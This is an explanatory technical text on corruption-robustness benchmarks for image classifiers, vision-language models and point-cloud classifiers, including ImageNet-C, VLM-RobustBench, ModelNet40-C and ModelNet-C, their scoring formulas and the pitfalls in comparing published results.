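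$$\text{relative CE}_c=\frac{(E_{1,c}-E_{\text{clean}})+\dots+(E_{5,c}-E_{\text{clean}})}{(A_{1,c}-A_{\text{clean}})+\dots+(A_{5,c}-A_{\text{clean}})}$$

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, which could also mean that the clean error is subtracted from the total only once. The published results show that it is subtracted at each severity level. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to an average of 70.9%, or 47.0 points. AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, or 45.1 points. The ratio is 1.04, or 104%, which matches the published value of 104. Subtracting the clean error only once would give 83. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) prints the formula with the brackets.

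| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate but hardly more robust. Two later families of networks, DenseNet and ResNeXt, improved on both scores. The clearest case is DenseNet-121, which does worse than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but better on corrupted ones.

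Like the generalisation gap, relative mCE can make a less accurate network look better. On JPEG compression, AlexNet's error rises by only 17 points and ResNet-50's by 23, which gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 132, even though its error on the compressed images is lower (47% against AlexNet's 61%). Small denominators, such as AlexNet's 17 points here, can raise the average considerably, so it makes sense to read relative mCE alongside the clean error and the mCE.

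### Differences in files and code

Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image in the fog set has both fog and some compression. The alternative is to compute the corruption in memory and pass the result directly to the network.

Applying the corruptions in memory instead of using the stored files can change a conclusion. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tests a network trained on clean images and one trained on noisy images each way. Averaged over the five fog severities, training on noise lowered accuracy by 5.9 points with corruptions applied in memory (59.9% to 54.0%) but by only 0.1 points on the stored files (52.4% to 52.3%). Someone who used only the stored files would conclude that noise training did no harm in fog. At the fourth severity of contrast, the clean-trained network's accuracy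 was 30.7% in memory and 16.2% on the files. Taori and colleagues treated the two versions as separate tests for this reason.

Scores also differ between research teams that use the same network design and the same test. *AugMix* (2019), which introduced a training method of that name, reports an mCE of 80.6 for its standard ResNet-50, against the original 76.7, even though both networks had a clean error of 23.9%. The three noise scores were within two points of the original ones, but those for snow, fog, brightness and contrast were eight or nine points higher. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) reports a lower mCE of 71.4 for a plain ResNet-50 with a clean error of 23.5%. Differences in training and image handling could both contribute, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

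A nine-point spread between baselines is as large as many claimed improvements. AugMix reduced the mCE to 68.4, a gain of 12.2 points over its own baseline, but the gain would be only 3.0 points against the baseline of 71.4. The fair comparison is with a baseline from the same codebase, because a gain over a baseline taken from another paper may reflect the difference between the two codebases.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, mention that slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines are in use, and took their AlexNet errors from another team. On CIFAR-10-C, a related test with images of 32 by 32 pixels, some teams divide by the errors of their own ordinary network, so an mCE of 64 there isn't relative to AlexNet. CIFAR-10-C is also a poor substitute for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and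 Surface Variations*, the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, warned that results on such small images don't predict results on larger ones.

### Training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. The 2018 version of the paper ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages it and asks researchers to state whether they did it. Researchers may train on other distortions, and they can use four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) to tune a method before the final test.

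The rule is easy to break by accident. AutoAugment, a popular recipe for altering training images, includes changes of brightness and contrast, which are also test corruptions. Fischer and Alemi used it on CIFAR-10 without knowing this, and later wrote that their results were not suitable for direct comparison with others. The AugMix team removed the overlapping operations from its recipe, and the anti-aliasing team kept only 10 of the 14 operations in the recipe it used.

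Excluding only the tested corruption from training is not enough, because the corruptions resemble one another. Training a network on shot noise and speckle noise, for example, in effect trains it on impulse noise too. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions except one and then tested them on that one. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 84.6% to 95.0% on defocus blur.

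The same problem can affect a method that follows the rule exactly. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) tested several training methods on ImageNet-C and on ten other corruptions, chosen to look as different from the ImageNet-C ones as possible. On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to patches of the training images, had nearly the same average error, at 49.2% and 49.3%, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary network. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix had 52.4%, Patch Gaussian 56.6% and the ordinary network 57.7%, so Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage over the ordinary network. Its good score on ImageNet-C was probably due in large part to the benchmark's noise corruptions, which resemble what it trains on.

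### What an average hides

ResNet-50's mean CE of 76.7 doesn't show that its CEs range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass. Averaging over severities also hides large differences. In the in-memory test of contrast, the clean-trained network's accuracy averaged 45.2%, but it fell from 68.2% at the first severity to 9.7% at the fifth. For a camera used only in slightly flat lighting, the accuracy at the first severity is the relevant figure.

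The average can also mislead anyone who cares about a single corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from the images before classifying them, and the mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They think this was probably because the noise-removal program slightly blurred images that had no noise, which cancelled the benefit on those that did. Evening out local contrast before classification lowered the mCE to 74.5.

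### Why a cure for noise can hurt in fog

Yin and colleagues offer an explanation of these trade-offs in terms of spatial frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and represent broad features, such as a bright sky above a dark sea. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and represent edges and fine texture.

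Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so a larger share of it is in the high frequencies. Blur removes or alters the photograph's high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes act mainly on the low ones. A network that relies on fine detail should therefore lose accuracy under both noise and blur, and one that relies on the broad layout should lose more accuracy under fog and low contrast.

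Ordinary networks use fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images filtered to keep only the highest frequencies, which left almost nothing a person could see. The networks still reached more than 50% accuracy.

To test the account, the team compared four ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the corruptions computed in memory. The first had ordinary training, and the second was trained on images with Gaussian noise. The third had a low-pass filter in front of it, which passes only low frequencies, and the fourth had a high-pass filter, which removes the very lowest ones. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

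| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Training on noise and filtering out high frequencies both improved performance on noise and blur but hurt it in fog and at low contrast. The high-pass filter had the opposite effect. Over the 12 corruptions that the team could compute in memory, the noise-trained network had the better average, 57.4% against 50.9%, but that average alone doesn't show the losses in fog and at low contrast.

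The results in the table also show how noise and blur can degrade different networks although both act on high frequencies. Noise training added 24.7 points on Gaussian noise but only 2.7 on defocus blur, while the low-pass filter added 4.1 and 7.8. A network that never receives fine detail loses little when blur removes it. But noise also disturbs the low frequencies that pass through the filter, and the filtered network wasn't trained on those disturbances. This last step is an inference from the spectra, and the experiment didn't test it separately.

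The account may also explain the odd result with the stored fog files. JPEG compression mostly damages fine detail, and a network trained on noise relies less on it. The network's better tolerance of compression could have offset the accuracy it lost to the fog.

The frequency of a corruption is a decent guide to which networks will fail on noise and blur, but a weak guide to how to fix failures on low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise with the same spectrum as fog lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy at the strongest fog severity from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but can't ignore low frequencies, because those hold most of an image's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to obtain than robustness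 to noise.

### Scores of current models

The best published scores are now far below ResNet-50's. The next table comes from *DINOv3*, which uses linear probes on frozen networks, as it does for ImageNet-R.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
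| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 score the same on ImageNet-R and nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but they are 7.3 points apart on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C is therefore still useful for choosing between strong models that score about the same on the other two tests.

Size alone doesn't explain the ranking. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), and both do better than EVA-CLIP, which has 18 billion. Wang and colleagues tested a range of networks with a single codebase and also found that robustness to corruptions doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the model or of its training set.

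It is unclear from the results table whether these errors are raw or divided by AlexNet's, which averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions. If DINOv3's 19.6 is an mCE, the network gets roughly 15% of the corrupted images wrong, about 4 points more than its clean error of 11.6%. If it is a raw error, corruption adds 8 points, and the mCE would be about 25. Either way, DINOv3 does much better than ResNet-50, which has a raw error of 61% and an mCE of 76.7.

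Smaller networks remain well behind. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports ImageNet-C scores of 42.5 for its CPolyNeXt-L, which has 57 million parameters, and 42.6 for CAFormer-B36, which has 99 million. The 0.1 difference is much smaller than the differences between codebases, so CPolyNeXt-L can fairly be treated as matching CAFormer-B36.

### Corruption tests for models that answer questions

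Many systems now use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Unlike a classifier, such a model can sometimes answer correctly without the image, using the wording of the question and general knowledge, so a corruption test has to measure how much the uncorrupted image contributes to the answers.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They altered the images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three severities and 7 as on-off changes such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 conditions. The questions were multiple choice: 869 from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects. The main results are averages over nine of the models.

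Removing the image lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Corruption could therefore lower accuracy less on MMMU-Pro, so a small drop there is weak evidence of robustness. Saxena and colleagues account for this by dividing each drop in accuracy from corruption by the drop from removing the image.

On MMBench, most mild corruptions had almost no effect on scores, but a few corruptions lowered them substantially. Enlarging the image with a crude resampling method at the highest severity lowered scores by up to 34 points, and turning it upside down lowered them by 10.3. The mildest frosted glass blur reduced scores by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening reduced them by only 1.6.

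Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. This is partly because they set the severities separately for each corruption, so "low" blur isn't necessarily milder than "high" darkening. Their stronger evidence is that frosted glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high severity on both sets of questions. ImageNet-C's five severities are based on the assumption that more damage makes an image harder for a model, which failed here even within a single corruption. They suspect that this kind of blur disrupts the small patches these models cut an image into, but they didn't test this.

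They also report an mCE, with a different reference model for each set of questions. Qwen3-VL-30B scores 62.9 on MMBench, relative to Gemma-3-12B. That number can't be compared with ImageNet-C scores or with the same model's 89.0 on MMMU-Pro, where the reference is Molmo2-8B. Some of the small differences could be due to chance, since one question in 532 is worth 0.2 points. On MMMU-Pro, the average corruption appeared to help Qwen3-VL-4B slightly.

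In a much smaller test, Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images on which a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 500 million had both answered correctly. Each model then got three wrong. With so few images and mistakes, the test could have detected only a large difference between the two.

### Following each image through the damage

A drop in accuracy is a net figure. If accuracy falls by 5 points, the classifier may have gone from right to wrong on 5% of the images and from wrong to right on none, or from right to wrong on 12% and from wrong to right on 7%. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each classifier's answer for a clean image with its answer for the corrupted copy. They ran 44 image classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with nine corruptions at severities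 2 and 4. Each pair of answers falls into one of five states: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, the same wrong answer twice, or two different wrong answers.

Pairing each image's clean and damaged answers matters most when a system acts only on confident answers. Suppose a system accepts answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more and refers the rest to a person. The classifier labels two clean images of lighthouses correctly, the first with confidence 0.9 and the second with 0.6. On the damaged copies, it gives one correct answer with confidence 0.6 and one wrong answer with confidence 0.8. If the wrong answer is for the first image, damage has turned an accepted correct answer into an accepted mistake. If it is for the second image, the system now refers the first image to a person and accepts a mistake on the second, which it would have referred when clean. The separate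 lists of clean and damaged answers, and so the drop in accuracy, are the same in both cases.

Wei and colleagues also used the pairs to choose images for expensive physical testing. They had 1,000 photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then rephotographed under many camera and lighting settings. For each image that a classifier got right when clean, they averaged the probability it gave the correct class over 18 simulated corruptions. They ranked the images from lowest to highest average and checked how many of the real failures were near the top of the list.

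Under mild recapture conditions, the 20% of images ranked riskiest using simulated corruption contained 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints. Choosing 20% of images at random would find about 20% of the failures. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%, so simulated corruption helps, but the simpler method achieves most of the improvement over random selection. When the researchers gave each image the score of another image of the same class, the ranking lost most of its ability to predict failures. The scores therefore reflect the particular photograph as well as the difficulty of its class.

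Under the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was barely better than chance. The method also needs 18 extra runs of the classifier per image, which the 20% budget doesn't count. It has been tested on only one pool of images, and nobody has yet checked whether people can still recognise the objects in all the recaptured photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues studied a related question, using 1,000 naturally blurry photographs to test whether simulated blur is a good substitute for real blur.

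## Testing a 3D classifier on corrupted point clouds with ModelNet40-C

Damage to a point cloud consists of missing points, misplaced points and points where there is no object. ModelNet40-C simulates 15 kinds of damage on the 2,468 test objects of ModelNet40, with five versions of each kind, which gives 75 damaged copies of the test set, or 185,100 point clouds. Researchers train classifiers on ModelNet40's clean shapes. Sun and colleagues, who built ModelNet40-C, reserve it for testing but allow training on similar corruptions if researchers disclose it.

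### How each corruption works

The 15 common corruptions form three groups of five. Density corruptions change how many points cover each part of the shape:

- Occlusion: a program picks a viewpoint, traces rays from it to the surface of the original CAD model, and places points only where the rays land. The far side of the object gets none.
- LiDAR: the program does the same, then arranges the points in lines like those of a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses.
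- Density increase: the program picks random points as anchors, finds each anchor's nearest neighbours, and adds points to these clusters.
- Density decrease: the program thins out the clusters.
- Cutout: the program deletes the 50 points nearest to each anchor. In a cloud of 1,024 points, one such hole removes about 5%.

Noise corruptions move points slightly or add new ones. Each cloud fits inside a cube with sides of length 2, so a shift of 0.05 is 2.5% of the cube's width.

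- Uniform noise and Gaussian noise: every point moves by a small random amount. The two differ in the distribution that supplies the amounts.
- Impulse noise: some of the points move by 0.05, and the rest stay where they are.
- Upsampling: new points appear within 0.05 of existing ones.
- Background: new points appear at random anywhere in the cube.

Transformation corruptions change the whole shape:

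- Rotation: the object turns by at most 15 degrees.
- Shear: the object slants, as it would in a scan from a moving sensor.
- Three deformations: the program lays a grid of 5 × 5 × 5 control points, 125 in all, over the object and shifts each one in a random direction. The points in between follow smoothly.

The three deformations differ in how they move the points between the control points. One uses free-form deformation, a technique from computer graphics. The other two use radial basis functions (RBF), which depend only on the distance *x* from a control point. "RBF" uses √(x² + *r*²), where *r* is a constant, and "inverse RBF" uses its reciprocal. Sun and colleagues left out moving and resizing the whole object, because classifiers normally centre and rescale each cloud first, which undoes both.

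Most corruptions have five severities, as in ImageNet-C, with a higher severity meaning more anchors, more stray points or longer shifts. Occlusion and LiDAR are exceptions because Sun and colleagues found it hard to define how severe a blocked view is. They used five viewpoints instead, spaced 72 degrees apart around the object and 30 to 60 degrees off the horizontal plane. "Severity 5" of occlusion is therefore a view from another side, and there is no reason to expect it to be harder than "severity 1".

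Anyone can rebuild the set from the published code, but Sun warns in *ModelNet40-C*, the benchmark's online repository, that the program needs a monitor attached because its graphics library can't render in the background. The repository also links to a finished copy, which is safer for comparisons because a rebuilt set may contain different random draws.

### The score

The score is the plain average error. Write ER with the subscripts *s* and *c* for a classifier's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s* (or viewpoint *s*). The evaluator averages over the five versions of each corruption and then over the 15 corruptions:

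$$\text{ER}_c=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{ER}_{s,c}\qquad\qquad \text{ER}_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{ER}_c$$

Sun and colleagues print both formulas as sums, without the fractions, but the numbers in their tables are averages. The sums would give PointNet, one of the networks they tested, a score of more than 2,100%.

Unlike the mCE of ImageNet-C, this score doesn't use a reference model, so an error of 26% simply means that the classifier got 26% of the corrupted clouds wrong. But corruptions that are hard for every network influence the score more than easy ones.

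### Results for six networks

Sun and colleagues trained six networks the same way, using 1,024 points per object, 300 passes through the training data, and random shifts and rescaling of the shapes. The control is the clean ModelNet40 test set. Unlike the control for ImageNet-R, it needs no adjustment, because the clean and corrupted sets contain the same objects in the same 40 classes. The average error was 7.4% on the clean objects and 26.1% on the corrupted ones, a generalisation gap of 18.7 percentage points.

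| Corruption | Average error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 71.6% | 54.9% (PointNet) | 82.2% (SimpleView) |
| Occlusion | 55.0% | 51.8% (RSCNN) | 59.2% (DGCNN) |
| Background | 48.0% | 18.3% (RSCNN) | 93.6% (PointNet) |
| Impulse noise | 33.2% | 24.6% (SimpleView) | 46.2% (RSCNN) |
| Rotation | 26.9% | 18.1% (PCT) | 36.8% (PointNet) |
| Upsampling | 17.6% | 14.0% (PointNet) | 20.1% (RSCNN) |
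| RBF deformation | 16.6% | 13.0% (PCT) | 19.2% (RSCNN) |
| Uniform noise | 16.4% | 12.1% (PCT) | 24.6% (RSCNN) |
| Shear | 16.3% | 11.5% (PCT) | 25.4% (PointNet) |
| Free-form deformation | 16.2% | 12.4% (PCT) | 21.3% (PointNet) |
| Inverse RBF deformation | 15.9% | 12.6% (PCT) | 18.6% (RSCNN) |
| Gaussian noise | 15.6% | 13.9% (PCT) | 18.3% (RSCNN) |
| Cutout | 14.4% | 10.7% (PointNet++) | 20.1% (SimpleView) |
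| Density decrease | 13.9% | 10.0% (PointNet++) | 17.3% (DGCNN) |
| Density increase | 13.8% | 10.5% (PointNet) | 16.8% (RSCNN) |

Five of the 15 corruptions cause most of the errors, and the other ten roughly double the clean error rate. LiDAR and occlusion together account for almost a third of all errors.

Cutout and occlusion both remove points, but occlusion removes a whole side of the shape, and the networks made almost four times as many errors on it. Tests that delete points at random or in small clusters are therefore poor predictors of how a network will perform when one side of an object is hidden. Some of the occluded shapes may be hard for people too. Sun and colleagues didn't measure human accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the 55% error rate on occluded shapes a perfect classifier could avoid.

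Rotation raises the error surprisingly far for such small angles, probably because ModelNet40's shapes are all in a standard orientation, so the training data contains no tilted objects. Background points and impulse noise also raise the error much more than Gaussian noise does, even though they affect only a minority of the points and Gaussian noise moves every point.

### Why the networks fail in different places

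The networks differ mainly in how they combine information from neighbouring points. The table gives the average error on each group of corruptions.

| Network | Grouping of points | Clean | Density | Noise | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | none | 9.3% | 28.3% | 32.7% | 24.0% |
| PointNet++ | fixed radius | 7.0% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 17.6% |
| RSCNN | fixed radius | 7.7% | 32.8% | 25.5% | 20.4% |
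| DGCNN | nearest neighbours | 7.4% | 37.4% | 25.7% | 14.6% |
| PCT | nearest neighbours, then attention | 7.1% | 34.8% | 28.1% | 13.5% |
| SimpleView | none (2D views) | 6.1% | 37.7% | 23.6% | 20.3% |

PointNet passes each point separately through the same small network, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points. It has no features that describe a neighbourhood, and Sun and colleagues think this is why it did best on density corruptions, which change neighbourhoods. That explanation fits only partly, because most of PointNet's lead over PointNet++ comes from the LiDAR corruption, and PointNet++ did better on cutout and density decrease.

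PointNet's error on point clouds with added background points was 93.6%, little better than the 97.5% expected from random guessing among 40 classes. The step that keeps only the largest value probably explains this too, since a single stray point can supply that value in place of a point on the real object.

The remaining point-based networks do use neighbourhoods. DGCNN and PCT use k-nearest-neighbour grouping, which gives each point a fixed number of neighbours, however far away they are. PointNet++ and RSCNN use a ball query, which includes only points within a fixed radius. If a few stray points float near a chair leg that has few points of its own, a nearest-neighbour search may include them to reach its fixed number, but a ball query leaves out any that lie beyond the radius. On background points, the two ball-query networks had errors of 18.6% and 18.3%, compared with 53.1% for DGCNN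 and 57.9% for PCT.

Comparing two networks with two others gives weak evidence, because the designs differ in other ways. But *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) found the same pattern on ModelNet-C, a separate benchmark. *Structure-First Point Cloud Learning with Mapper Region Graphs* (You, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found it again with newly trained networks. When ModelNet-C added random points around the object, accuracy in the 2026 paper was 70.9% for PointNet++ and 58.0% for RSCNN, compared with 30.9% for DGCNN and 36.9% for PCT.

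The supposed drawback of ball queries is less certain. Ren and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour grouping is more robust when whole clusters are missing, because a ball near the hole contains too few points, while a nearest-neighbour search finds replacements further away. In their test, PointNet++ made 1.8 times as many errors as DGCNN on such shapes. But PointNet++ had a lower error rate than DGCNN on ModelNet40-C's cutout corruption (10.7% against 15.4%), and in the new training runs both networks reached 67.7% accuracy on ModelNet-C's missing clusters.

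PCT, a transformer, had the lowest error of the six networks on all five transformations, but it beat DGCNN by only about one percentage point. Sun and colleagues credit PCT's global view of the shape, since these corruptions change the whole object but leave the surface locally smooth. A shorter workshop paper, *ModelNet40-C* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), added four more networks, including CurveNet and PointMLP, which are not transformers and averaged 11.7% and 13.4% error on the transformations. Attention may therefore help with smooth deformation, but a network can do as well without it.

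SimpleView turns the point cloud into 2D images from several sides and classifies them with an image network. Of the six classifiers, it had the lowest error on clean data and the second-highest on corrupted data. Ren and colleagues suggest that projection reduces the effect of small shifts in the points but works less well when points are scarce. Their results fit this, since SimpleView made fewer errors than DGCNN on jittered shapes and more on thinned ones.

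### How the average depends on its parts

PointNet has the worst average of the six networks, and the table below shows how much of that is due to the background-points corruption. The middle column averages the other 14 corruption types, and the last column covers only the two that imitate a scanner with a blocked view.

| Network | All 15 types | Without background | Occlusion and LiDAR only |
|---|---|---|---|
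| PointNet | 28.3% | 23.7% | 53.6% |
| PointNet++ | 23.6% | 23.9% | 60.6% |
| DGCNN | 25.9% | 23.9% | 70.1% |
| RSCNN | 26.2% | 26.8% | 60.1% |
| PCT | 25.5% | 23.1% | 66.7% |
| SimpleView | 27.2% | 25.8% | 68.9% |

PointNet's 15 errors add up to 424.7, for a mean of 28.3. Leaving out the 93.6 for background points brings the total to 331.1 and the mean of the remaining 14 to about 23.7. That moves PointNet from last place to second, behind PCT. PointNet++ drops from first place to a tie for third, because its advantage came from the background points, which the other networks handled badly.

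In the last column, PointNet is the best of the six networks by more than six percentage points, so which network is most robust depends on the application. A warehouse scanner whose software already removes stray points faces a mix of corruptions much closer to the last two columns than to the first. The published tables list the 15 errors by corruption type, so someone choosing a network for the scanner can weight them to match its mix of corruptions.

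### The same networks with a different training recipe

The workshop paper reported that PointMLP, then a new network, had a low error of 6.3% on clean data but an error of 31.9% on corrupted data, which was worse than PointNet's. PointMLP misclassified 95.2% of the LiDAR clouds. Sun and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to clean data.

You and colleagues later trained a dozen networks, all with the same recipe of their own. They used 1,024 points and left out aggressive data augmentation, label smoothing (a softened form of the training labels) and averaging over several test runs. They report accuracy, which the table converts to error.

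| Network | Error, 2022 | Error, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| PointNet++ | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| DGCNN | 25.9% | 22.9% |
| RSCNN | 26.2% | 26.8% |
| PCT | 25.5% | 22.1% |
| SimpleView | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| PointMLP | 31.9% | 23.7% |
| PointMLP-Elite | 33.4% | 24.2% |

With the 2026 recipe, error changed by more than two points for five of the eight networks. PointMLP's error fell by 8.2 points and SimpleView's rose by 6.5, so the training recipe can matter more than the network's design. PointMLP now ranks in the middle of the field, and the claim that it overfits seems to reflect one training run more than the network itself. You et al. didn't vary the parts of the recipe one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

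Their own network, Mapper-GNN, performed best in their comparison. It divides the point cloud into overlapping regions, then passes information between regions that share points. Its error was 20.9%, or 20.4% with a second setting of the regions, and it has only 0.6 million parameters. The best competitor, Ren and colleagues' RPC, had an error of 21.2%. Mapper-GNN's lead is far smaller than the variation in the table, so confirming it would take several training runs.

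Published scores can also contain mistakes. The repository lists PointMLP-Elite's mean error as 32.4%, but the workshop paper gives 33.4%, which matches the average of its error rates for the 15 corruption types.

### ModelNet-C and other sets with similar names

ModelNet-C, a benchmark from Ren and colleagues that is easily confused with ModelNet40-C, uses the same ModelNet40 test objects and five severities but has only seven corruptions. They rotate the shape slightly, stretch it by a different factor in each direction, jitter all the points, drop points at random, drop whole clusters, add stray points throughout a sphere, and add clusters of points near the surface. Ren and colleagues chose these as building blocks and regard real damage as a combination of them. For example, they treat leftover background in a scan as added stray points plus added clusters.

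Its score is an mCE, calculated as in ImageNet-C but with DGCNN as the baseline instead of AlexNet and without multiplying by 100. DGCNN therefore scores 1.000, and lower is better. PCT scored 0.925, PointNet++ 1.072 and PointNet 1.422.

PointNet++ is worse than DGCNN on ModelNet-C but better on ModelNet40-C, partly because the two benchmarks use different corruptions and partly because they score errors differently. Dividing PointNet++'s error by DGCNN's on each of ModelNet40-C's 15 corruptions and averaging the ratios gives 1.01, which puts PointNet++ slightly behind even though its average error is 2.3 points lower. Its much lower error on background points (18.6% against 53.1%) adds only one ratio of 0.35 to the average. Its higher errors on impulse noise, rotation and uniform noise, where DGCNN's errors are smaller than on background points, each add a ratio of about 1.4. PCT scores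 0.96 by the same method, the best of the three.

ModelNet-C also has no ray-traced occlusion. Ren and colleagues treat a blocked view as one cause of missing clusters, but networks tested on ModelNet40-C handled missing clusters far better than a missing side, so a good ModelNet-C score is weak evidence that a classifier handles occlusion well.

Ren and colleagues also forbid training on operations similar to the test corruptions in ModelNet-C. Sun and colleagues allow this for ModelNet40-C if researchers declare it, so a method that is acceptable on ModelNet40-C can break the rules of ModelNet-C.

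Before 2022, most researchers wrote their own robustness tests. Ren and colleagues list 16 earlier papers on point-cloud classifiers, of which 14 tested random removal of points and only one tested removal of a whole region. Earlier claims of robustness therefore rest mostly on one of the easier kinds of damage. The creators of RobustPointSet, a shared test set from 2020, found that simple data augmentation (training on altered copies of the shapes) did little against corruptions absent from the training data. Sun and colleagues object that RobustPointSet's corruptions don't represent realistic damage.

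Other names are just as easy to mix up:

- ModelNet-C belongs to a suite called PointCloud-C, whose second half, ShapeNet-C, tests part segmentation, the task of assigning each point to a part such as a wing or a leg.
- *MAMVI* (2026), on a method that adapts to test data, uses a different ShapeNet-C. This one applies ModelNet40-C's 15 corruptions to a collection of 55 classes, and the task is classification.
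- ScanObjectNN-C, a damaged version of a set of real scans, exists in a version with seven corruptions and a version with 15.

Papers that use the same test set may use different parts of it. Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt-As-You-Walk Through the Clouds*, tested on ModelNet40-C at severity 5 only. *Adapting Point Cloud Analysis via Multimodal Bayesian Distribution Learning* (2026) has results on ModelNet-C's corruptions at severity 2 only. Neither paper's results are comparable to an average over all five severities. For ModelNet40-C's occlusion and LiDAR corruptions, a severity-5 test also covers only one of the five viewpoints.

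### A benchmark of 20 models

*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) compares a larger set of ten architectures, each trained in two ways. Three are rotation-invariant, meaning their output stays the same however the object is turned. Two more build rotation into their internal features in a related way. The other five are standard designs such as PointNet++ and DGCNN.

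The test uses 300 objects from only ten of the 40 classes. Chowdhury and colleagues left out bottles, vases and cones because they look nearly the same from every side. They trained each model for 80 epochs and tested the version that was most accurate on held-out training data. This is stricter than the method of Ren and colleagues, who chose the version that did best on the clean test objects. ModelNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those objects, so their choice used some information from the test.

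The first kind of training was ordinary, and the second added a penalty whenever the network's internal representation of a clean shape differed from that of a rotated, noisy or partly hidden copy. The table shows some of the 20 results. mCE is relative to the ordinary DGCNN, and lower is better.

| Network | Training | Clean error | Corrupted error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | ordinary | 10.1% | 33.7% | 2.062 |
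| PointNet++ | ordinary | 11.0% | 24.4% | 1.545 |
| DGCNN | ordinary | 6.6% | 19.4% | 1.000 |
| PointMLP | ordinary | 7.7% | 23.8% | 1.241 |
| RIConv++ (rotation-invariant) | ordinary | 9.9% | 22.5% | 1.194 |
| PointNet++ | with penalty | 10.7% | 19.9% | 1.225 |
| DGCNN | with penalty | 5.9% | 21.2% | 1.200 |
| PointMLP | with penalty | 5.7% | 17.7% | 0.966 |
| RIConv++ (rotation-invariant) | with penalty | 6.2% | 17.7% | 0.950 |

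Rotation invariance by itself brought no clear advantage. Under ordinary training, DGCNN beat all three rotation-invariant networks. This makes sense because only one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions rotates the object, and by no more than 15 degrees. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that rotation-invariant networks were among the most sensitive to noise on four of the five datasets they studied.

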